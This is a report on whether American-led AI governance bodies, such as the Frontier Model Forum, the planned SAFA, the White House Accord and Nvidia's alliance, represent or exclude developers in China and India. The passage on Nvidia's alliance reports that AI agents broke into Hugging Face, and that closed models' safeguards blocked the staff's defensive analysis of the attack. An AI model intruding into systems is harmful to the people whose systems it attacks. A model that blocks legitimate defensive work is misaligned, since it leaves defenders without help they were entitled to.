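# American-led AI governance bodies and the exclusion of developers in China and India

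## Where advanced AI is built and what a governance body does

AI governance is the set of rules, tests and institutions that companies and governments use to try to limit the harm AI can do. American firms have taken on much of this work for the most capable systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit for AI safety, in 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning an industry regulator, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American firms signed the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment on internal controls and audits.

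Companies in China and India also train AI models, and a model released in one country is soon used in others. This raises the question of whether a body of American firms can represent developers elsewhere, and how useful its rules are if it can't. When one country holds most of the chips, capital and companies behind the strongest AI, its rivals may also see that lead as a threat, and may see the safety rules its firms write as part of that advantage. How serious these problems are depends on how concentrated the industry is in one country.

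### What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. Because that level keeps rising, the FMF defines frontier models by comparison with older ones. A general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms, on standard benchmarks or on tests for dangerous capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company whose best model trails the leader by half a year would therefore normally qualify.

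Such a model is a very large neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train it, engineers feed it huge amounts of text and code, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months, then train the network further on particular tasks and on human judgements of its answers. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that finishing in a reasonable time takes thousands of specialised chips working together. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

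The largest AI supercomputer that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). It had 200,000 AI chips, cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The performance of the leading machines had been doubling every nine months, and their hardware cost had been doubling every year. On that trend, the leading machine of mid-2026 would cost about $14 billion, excluding the building and power supply. Research staff add a substantial and rising share to the cost of development.

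The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual counter-example. As 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts, DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones and said that training had cost just $6 million. That sum covered the final training run but excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the machines. DeepSeek still needed chips, though it got a great deal out of a small supply.

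Developers with enough money cannot always buy AI chips. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML in Europe for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and Nvidia in the United States for AI chip design. New factories take years to build, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that by May 2026 chip production had become the limit on how fast anyone could add compute.

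Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United Nations panel adds another input, access to existing frontier models. Developers increasingly use today's best model to help build the next one, which helps those already ahead extend their lead.

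### Computing power and models by country

The most quoted figures on national shares come from the United Nations panel, which took its compute figures from Pilz and colleagues and its model figures from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *2026 AI Index Report*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer count of compute, using customs records to work out where AI chips have ended up since 2022.

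| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of known AI supercomputers, by location (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI compute by the country where it ended up (Epoch AI) | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Notable AI models, by home of the developer (United Nations) | 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The figures in the top row are incomplete and old. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers about 500 systems that they could find in public sources, not "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers", as the panel describes them. They estimate that these systems make up 10 to 20% of existing capacity. The dataset includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. They think the national split is sound, having checked it against other data, but Chinese owners are harder to track than American ones,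 so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound. The figures date from March 2025. If the computing power of the leading machines has kept doubling every nine months, those of December 2026 are about five times as powerful.

A count by location also doesn't show who is using the machines. Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented machines made up roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute that can train the most advanced models. Smuggling makes the count even less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, around a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

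The measured gap between the United States and China depends partly on the numerical precision used to rate the chips, which run faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Pilz and colleagues measure every machine at 16-bit precision to get their figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, a ratio of five to one. When they instead rate each machine at the lowest precision its chips support, the United States has 850,000 H100-equivalents and China has 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Epoch AI's customs data give about seven to one, and 80,000 Hours cites sixteen to one. No one of these ratios is firm enough to rely on alone, but all of them leave the United States far ahead of China, and China far ahead of any other single country.

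The gap between the United States and China is wider in money than in chips. The Next Web (2026), citing the Stanford survey, reported that American private investment in AI is 23 times China's, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Private investment understates the Chinese effort because the state pays for part of it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists state support that includes subsidised computing, state-backed laboratories and an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups.

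Models are spread more evenly across countries than any of the inputs. The American lead is at least five to one in compute but only 59 to 35 in notable models. The model count is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on judgments about which models are notable and many of them are nowhere near the frontier. But safety rules apply to models, and a body that every American developer had joined would still leave out 48 of the 107 notable models of 2025. Measured by chips, the same body would seem to cover three-quarters of the field.

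### China, India and the other developers

China is the only country close behind the United States. Its best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies release most of their best models as open-weight models, which means that anyone can download and run the trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them.

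India has many AI users and software engineers but no frontier model. It depends on imported AI chips, memory and production tools, according to *Computing for Power* in India's World. Its national AI programme subsidises access to computing power. Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, warned in the Hindustan Times in July 2026 that the age of AI might arrive "with Indian users and Indian data, but without an Indian voice".

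Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France are almost the only prominent companies that build large models outside the United States and China, according to *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026).

An emerging developer is a company or public project that trains its own models but is behind the frontier or new to it. Indian model-builders clearly fit this definition. The strongest Chinese companies are a borderline case. Their best models trail the best American ones, but a lag of six months is well within the FMF's twelve-month limit, so they count as frontier models by the FMF's standard. Lack of capability is therefore a poor explanation if these companies are missing from an American-led body.

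### Four things a governance body can do

A governance body can set standards, test models, share information or enforce rules. Few bodies do all four, and what an excluded developer loses depends on which of these the body does.

A standard sets out what a careful developer does, such as which dangers to test for before release and which results should hold a model back. Outsiders can adopt a standard they didn't help write, but the people who write it choose which dangers it covers. The FMF concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks. These risks are grave everywhere, but a developer in Bengaluru or Nairobi has to think about others too. The United Nations panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. It gives the example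 of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money services in local languages. A standard drafted without anyone from such places could easily omit such risks.

Outsiders can freely test an open-weight model, but they need the developer's permission to test a closed one, and deeper checks require access to the model's inner workings. The United Nations panel found that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods themselves, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A developer in another country is even less able to check whether a rival's safety results are real.

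Members share information such as newly found weaknesses, attempts at misuse and accidents. Exclusion does more direct damage here than in the body's other work. If six firms learn of a trick that defeats the safeguards on their models and a seventh does not, the seventh firm's users remain exposed, as does anyone an attacker can reach through its model. But a report on a weakness also shows how to exploit it, which gives members a reason to limit who receives such reports.

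Enforcement means penalising a breach, such as with a fine, expulsion, or the loss of a licence or a market. It is the hardest of the four to do across borders, because a body can punish only those who have agreed to its authority or whom some government can compel. Open-weight models make it even harder. An enforcer can order a company to withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards. But once people have downloaded an open model's weights, they can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and the United Nations panel rates the developer's power to prevent misuse at that stage as "almost none". Rules for open-weight models therefore have to take effect before release, which requires the cooperation of the developer or its government.

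The FMF's three mandates are to support standards, advance the science of AI safety, and help companies, governments and researchers share information; they do not include enforcement.

### Companies, states and mixtures of the two

Company bodies draw their members, money and expertise from the industry. Members of the FMF, for example, fund it through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it. A self-regulatory organisation is also funded and staffed by its industry, but it sets and enforces rules for its members too, with or without a government regulator above it. SAFA would be one. American stockbrokers have long worked under another, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

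The argument for leaving the work to companies is that they understand the technology and most governments don't. The United Nations panel says that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to follow it. Companies also already make many of the important decisions, including those about safeguards and release, since private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. One weakness of this approach is that an industry body's members write the rules for their own conduct. Another is that when only a few firms in one country can afford to build the product, the body will consist of that country's firms unless someone works to prevent it.

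A body of states rests on treaties and laws, and its members can bind companies at home whether or not those companies agree. Its weakness is that many states take no part, and some that do may have little influence. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that are absent from the major discussions on AI governance. When 29 states agreed in July 2026 to found the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, many developing countries gained a seat. But Akbaruddin wrote that "a seat is not the same as influence" and that the test would be whether members could shape the organisation's priorities or would merely endorse China's.

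Mixed bodies combine the two, typically with companies writing the rules and a government backing them. The White House Accord is partly of this kind, since a president signed it alongside the companies, though it is a pledge with no organisation of its own. Government backing can supply the enforcement that a group of companies lacks, but it also ties the body to one state. A Chinese firm might conceivably join a technical forum run by American competitors; it is much harder to imagine one accepting an American regulator's oversight, or either government allowing it to.

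The General Assembly created the United Nations panel, but its forty members are scientists who serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from India, a broader spread than any company body offers. The panel's mandate is to assess evidence, and it cannot compel developers to do anything.

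## American-led AI governance bodies and who can join them

An American-led body is an organisation, accord or standards project on AI whose founders, funders or voting members are wholly or mainly American firms. Founders choose the body's purpose and write its first rules. Funders can threaten to stop paying, and voting members decide on later changes, including who else may join. The country where a body has its office also matters, because that country's sanctions may require even a body with members worldwide to turn some people away.

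The table applies these four tests to seven cases. It includes two of the cases, a research conference and a set of principles launched by a British king, because they are American in only some respects.

| Case | Founders | Funders | Members or signatories | Law it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | American technology firms, 2016 | Fees from member companies, among others | Companies, non-profits and research groups, many of them American | United States |
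| Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | Four American firms, 2023 | Member fees | Six American firms | United States |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not announced | Not decided | Not announced; no government overseer planned |
| White House Accord | President Trump and six American firms, 2026 | No common budget | The same six firms | United States, but with no penalties |
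| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia and 26 other organisations, 2026 | Not announced | More than 120 organisations, mostly American | Not announced |
| NeurIPS, a research conference | Academic researchers | Conference fees and sponsors | Researchers worldwide | United States |
| Dumfries House Principles | King Charles III and a British charity, 2026 | Not announced | No signatories; nearly all the companies named at the launch are American | None |

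The FMF is American on all four tests, and the Accord is American on every test that applies to a pledge without a budget. SAFA's founders are American, but they haven't yet decided most of what the other tests cover. NeurIPS doesn't meet the definition of an American-led body because its participants come from around the world and firms don't run it. But it is subject to American law, which was enough to set off a Chinese boycott in 2026.

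### How developers end up outside

A developer can be outside a body for four reasons. The body's own criteria may exclude it (exclusion by rule). A government may forbid the body to deal with the developer, or forbid the developer to join (exclusion by law). If no rule or law bars the developer, it may still be unable to pay the fee or may not have been invited (exclusion by cost or invitation). Or the developer may be free to join and choose not to.

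Each of these needs a different remedy. Members can quickly rewrite a criterion or waive a fee. They can't lift a sanction, though they can ask their government for a licence or move the body to another country. If a developer stays out by choice, the members have to offer it something it wants, and that may be impossible if its own government disapproves.

A membership list is poor evidence of why a developer is absent, because it doesn't show who applied, was invited or declined. The reasons also overlap in practice, since a company that doesn't apply because it expects to be refused has only partly chosen to stay out.

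Some American companies stay out of American-led bodies too. In July 2026, TechCentral described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the FMF. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should answer for its own products. Meta nevertheless belongs to the FMF and signed the White House Accord. So a Chinese or Indian company's absence from a list of members or signatories doesn't by itself show that the American companies on the list excluded it.

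### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

The best-documented case of a Chinese company inside an American-led body is the search company Baidu, which in 2018 became the first member of the Partnership on AI from China. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the founders of the partnership, which was set up in 2016 to study and recommend good practice. Non-profits and research organisations also joined.

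The Partnership on AI said that it would continue adding members in China. Its executive director, Terah Lyons, called any discussion of AI's future without China "an incomplete conversation". Baidu's AI leaders were to take part in the existing working groups, including one on AI in settings where failures endanger people.

Baidu left the Partnership on AI in 2020, when it was still the only Chinese member. It cited high membership fees and its own financial troubles, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a newsletter article that draws on reporting by Wired. Wired estimated that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Experts thought rising tension between the United States and China had more to do with the departure.

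The figures make it hard to believe that Baidu couldn't afford to stay, but they don't establish that it left for political reasons. A company under financial strain often cuts small expenses that bring it little, and the Partnership mostly did research and education and had no binding rules that Baidu needed to influence. The experts infer a political motive from the timing and the general climate, and the article contains no direct evidence that either government pressed Baidu to leave.

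Baidu chose to leave, and no rule or law forced it out. Whether it left because of money or politics is disputed. Baidu says cost was a factor, so a lower fee might have kept it in, but it would have made no difference if the experts are right that the reason was political.

### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is narrower than the Partnership on AI, admitting only companies that work with the most capable models. Even so, the FMF says it deliberately used a twelve-month margin to make its definition of a frontier model wider than the current state of the art, so that more organisations could contribute.

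According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join has to meet three sets of conditions:

- It must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that it has internal safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and that it supports outside evaluations and research on the effects of AI on society.
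- It must commit to taking part in the FMF's workshops and activities, and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

These conditions do not mention nationality. They exclude Indian developers because none of them has a frontier model, and they would exclude an American start-up in the same position. A company may also qualify by deploying frontier models at scale, so a large Indian firm that ran someone else's model for millions of customers could argue that it is eligible. But the FMF also says that it looks for an ability to "develop and deploy" such models, so it might reject that firm.

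Under the FMF's definition, a leading Chinese developer would qualify on capability. The FMF would have to judge whether it met the safety conditions, based on evidence of what it had published and how its internal reviews worked. This could be awkward for a Chinese applicant, which would be giving evidence about its internal safety processes to an organisation that its American competitors oversee. A French or Canadian applicant would face the same problem, but would have less reason to fear that the information might reach a hostile government.

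The FMF's legal form allows foreign members. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a category in American tax law that covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. As an American organisation, though, it must comply with American sanctions and export controls, regardless of its own membership criteria.

In mid-2025 the FMF's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of them American. Nothing suggests that a foreign developer has joined since. TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the FMF, which implies that no foreign developer had joined by July 2026. TechCentral also assumes that every major frontier lab is American, though the same article says the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are approaching frontier capability.

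Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France are also missing from the list. Neither is under American sanctions, so hostility between governments can't explain why every missing foreign company is absent. They may not be capable enough to qualify, or, as smaller companies, they may not think the three-year funding commitment is worthwhile. The published criteria don't indicate whether any Chinese company has applied or whether the members would accept one.

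### Hassabis's framework of July 2026

The FMF can recommend good practice but can't enforce it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that could eventually do so, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. TechCentral reported the proposal's main features.

AI companies would fund the new body, and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Its staff would test frontier models for their most dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and deception by autonomous AI agents.

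At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The requirement would apply to open and closed models from any country, but start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Hassabis hoped that companies would volunteer early because being tested would mark them out as important, and he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

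The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that government should have a role but preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. The labs' main disagreement was about who should hold the authority.

The important change for developers abroad would be making voluntary testing a condition of market access. A Chinese or Indian company could then be bound by the tests without belonging to the body that wrote them. This would give the rules wide coverage, meaning that they would bind a large share of the developers able to cause a given harm, but it would not improve representation. TechCentral objects that no African government would have a voice in a body that decided which models reached its market, and neither would India's government.

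It is doubtful that an American body could cover Chinese developers. Hassabis didn't explain how it would make them submit models for testing. The threat of losing the American market would put serious pressure on a company that sells a closed model there as a service, but less on the developer of an open-weight model. Washington could forbid American cloud companies to host an untested open model, but copies would still circulate. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, also rejects the thinking behind such controls, arguing that security comes from broad access and not from technological barriers. If that is the company's settled view, it would probably stay out of a voluntary scheme whatever the terms.

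Tom Wheeler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and former head of the American communications regulator, raised a more general objection. He said international standards bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets rules for banks, worked because ignoring them carried penalties. Without a penalty, Wheeler said, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". The second stage of Hassabis's framework addressed this objection, but it relied on the American government to supply the penalty.

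### SAFA without the government

The government soon withdrew from the plan. White House officials had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support for the order inside the administration, and both explanations can be true.

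On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Hassabis used the occasion to promote the July framework again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed three days later that it was working with the other two companies on the body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

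The plan gives SAFA four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice and accredit independent auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

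SAFA still takes FINRA as its model, but the comparison is weaker than it was in July. American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels can't operate normally. Nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards, and without a law behind it, it could at most expel or publicly criticise a member. A developer in China or India that never joined would have nothing to lose. The July framework might have reached foreign companies through the American market, whereas the autumn plan covers only companies that sign up.

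SAFA's reported scope is narrow even within the United States. 李 writes that the planners don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold that SAFA itself would set. Some people in the industry worry that this will create a barrier to entry, and that developers of open models will find it hard to take part in writing standards that later apply to them.

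Since most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, a first round that leaves out open models will also leave out most leading Chinese developers, even without a rule about nationality. Those developers would avoid the burden of testing but have no say in the founders' choice of benchmarks. Latecomers will find it hard to change a benchmark once auditors and insurers have built their practices around it.

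The three companies have not settled who may become a member, so it is too early to say that SAFA excludes anyone. Early signs suggest it will be an American institution. The working group's reported candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to the Trump administration until June; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. All the candidates come from American politics, business or research, and Beijing would be hard to persuade that a former American secretary of state was a neutral chair.

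No launch had been made public by early December 2026, which was still within the companies' own timetable. The labs also had not yet agreed on some basic points. In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field could agree to them, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

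### The White House Accord

While SAFA was still a plan, six companies made promises directly to the president: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Their agreement, signed on 29 September, is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reported the next day in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

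The Accord has four layers of control, which iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) sets out. Each company promises to:

- build internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems;
- create an internal team to run those controls;
- work with independent outside auditors;
- form an independent committee to oversee the teams doing the checking.

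Each layer is meant to catch failures in the one before. If the internal team misses a problem or doesn't report it, the auditor may find it, and the committee can ask why nobody acted. But the company hires the auditor, and the committee is part of the company's board. Unlike a FINRA member, a signatory does not answer to an outside authority.

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism either. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police each other. Trump did name the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues American companies for breaking their promises to the public.

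On 3 December, officials met the six companies and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. These commitments are tighter than those in the September text. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but the auditor's findings may never become public.

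Under the Accord, six companies now need outside auditors for frontier models. This work has few established standards, and SAFA plans to accredit the auditors who do it. If both projects go ahead, three American companies will have founded the body that decides who is fit to audit them and their competitors. If customers of a developer in Bengaluru or Hangzhou then came to expect an accredited audit, the developer would have to meet a standard it had no part in writing.

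Foreign developers are absent from the Accord because of how the White House arranged it. Companies signed after a roundtable with the president, so they needed an invitation, and every invited company that signed was American. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the FMF, are also absent from the Accord's six signatories, while Nvidia and xAI signed without belonging to the FMF. All eight companies across the two lists are American.

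A Chinese company is unlikely to sign a pledge alongside the American president, especially given how the pledge's supporters talk about it. After the meeting, Amodei said that the companies had to work together to win the AI race and "win safely". According to iDNES.cz's report of the December meeting, Trump set up a federal unit in October, under the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts so that America continues to lead the world in superintelligence. The Accord's safety measures may be sound, but officials and executives present them as part of a national effort to stay ahead of other countries, especially China.

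### Nvidia's alliance for open models

Huang signed the Accord, but Nvidia had already launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which takes a very different approach to membership. The alliance started in July 2026 with 27 founding members, including Microsoft, SpaceX, Dell and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. It aims to find and fix security flaws using AI models and tools that anyone can inspect. By early August it had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

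Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* pointed out that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were missing from the launch. The first three are the companies planning SAFA. American firms are thus divided over how to govern AI. The companies behind SAFA mainly sell access to closed models. Nvidia sells chips and does well when many developers build their own models, so it has a commercial interest in a governance scheme that treats open models as an asset.

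The alliance is American-led in both its founders and the balance of its membership, but it is far more international than the FMF. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Cohere and Mistral as partners, along with Samsung, NAVER and SK Telecom from South Korea, NTT from Japan, SAP and Siemens from Germany, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Infosys, the Indian IT services company, is also a partner. The list includes the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, but no Chinese company known for building frontier models, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba or Baidu.

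Their absence is striking because Nvidia's main argument for the alliance relies on a Chinese model. Earlier in the summer, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and code. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, which isn't a member of the alliance. They ran it on their own machines and used it to examine more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. Nvidia cites this as proof that defenders need open models.

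No published rule keeps Zhipu out. Nvidia invites governments, industry and researchers to join, and Lenovo's presence shows that a company with a Chinese head office can do so. Nvidia may not have approached Zhipu, or Zhipu may not have been interested, and politics could explain either. Nvidia frames the alliance as a choice facing "the United States and its partners", and Engadget reported at the time of the launch that the Trump administration was considering a wide ban on Chinese open models. An American company lobbying for open models in Washington would have good reason to avoid associating with the best-known Chinese developers of those models.

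An alliance working group is drafting guidelines for a confidential exchange of reports on AI security incidents and near misses, and what Zhipu loses as an outsider depends on how the project turns out. The members Nvidia names as contributors (itself, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat) are all headquartered in the United States. Under the draft, the exchange would inform those affected by an incident and publish recommendations drawn from many cases. Outsiders will benefit almost as much as members if it publishes enough, but Zhipu and its users will have to do without any useful detail that stays in the confidential reports.

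### American sanctions and the NeurIPS conference

Law played only a minor part in the cases so far, but it was central to a March 2026 dispute over NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, where tens of thousands of AI researchers meet each year. NeurIPS sets no rules for AI companies. Its foundation is based in San Diego, so American sanctions apply to the foundation wherever the conference meets, including in Sydney, the venue for December 2026.

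On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that linked to a broad government database of organisations under American sanctions, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). They indicated that they would not review or publish work from anyone in the database, which covers dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the policy effectively banned Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC as well. In 2025 China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

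Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, accused the NeurIPS organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The association stopped funding Chinese researchers to attend and said it would redirect the money to domestic conferences or international ones that respected Chinese academics. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee peer review.

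Four days after publishing the handbook, the organisers withdrew the policy and apologised. They had misunderstood their own lawyers, Baptista reported for Reuters, and the restriction should have covered only "Specially Designated Nationals", people and organisations on a much narrower sanctions list. The current policy, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, explains the legal reasoning. American law forbids providing services to anyone on that list, and reviewing, editing and publishing a paper would count as services. The conference therefore can't accept work from listed people or from anyone it reasonably believes to represent them or be affiliated with them. It will consider submissions from everyone else. (The policy attributes the list to the State Department. The Treasury keeps it.)

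The law thus excluded far fewer people than the organisers first thought. Most of the exclusion in those four days came from excessive caution. This caution is understandable, since an American organisation that breaks sanctions risks heavy penalties, while one that turns away a lawful paper usually risks at most a complaint. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that everyone tends to overreact "to be on the safe side". The FMF, SAFA and Nvidia's alliance all have American founders who face the same incentives, so their lawyers could still worry about a Chinese applicant who met every written criterion.

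The apology didn't end the boycott. The association stood by its decision not to count papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026 as achievements when it assessed scientists' work. A Chinese researcher who had held a senior reviewing role at the conference said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote: "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." National scientific bodies began asking the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make them more competitive.

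In under a week, an exclusion that began with American law, or a misreading of it, became one that Chinese institutions imposed on their own researchers. The organisers could correct their policy, but Chinese scientists could no longer assume they would always be welcome. An AI governance body would face a harder version of this problem because it would ask for confidential safety information, while a conference asks only for papers that researchers want to publish.

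### The Dumfries House Principles

The last case began outside the United States in September 2026, when King Charles III invited AI executives, officials and other public figures to Dumfries House in Scotland to ask whether they could agree on common principles. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) put the number of AI leaders at about 30. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on relations between the United States and Europe, then ran confidential discussions through the autumn, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The King launched the ten resulting principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

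Several of them deal with power as well as safety. Under one, "technical power confers no right to govern". Others would leave decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care to humans, and would have countries agree on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems. The foundation said it wasn't trying to prescribe a regulatory system, and there are no penalties or reporting duties.

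Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which draws on reports by the BBC and two news agencies, says that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none has formally signed. There is therefore no list of signatories' countries to check either. Royal sources cited the companies' part in the drafting and their attendance at the launch as signs of voluntary support.

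The companies represented at the launch are the closest thing to a membership list. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and Freedom Bunker adds Salesforce and Arm. Arm is a British chip designer majority-owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. The other six are American. Neither account names a Chinese or Indian company.

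A British convener thus brought together much the same companies as the White House had. Four of the Accord's six signatories were at the Palace, all but Meta and xAI. Invitations largely reflect the makeup of the industry, and a host who wants the strongest AI developers and starts from existing contacts will end up with a mostly American list. A charity meant to bring Americans and Europeans together has few contacts among developers in Hangzhou or Bengaluru.

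NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026) reported that Buckingham Palace confirmed China was represented at the September meeting but gave no details. The representative could have been a company executive, a diplomat or an academic, and it isn't clear whether anyone from China took part in the drafting that followed. Because nobody signs the principles, developers can influence them only during drafting, and the foundation held the drafting discussions in private.

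## Whether American firms can represent developers in other countries

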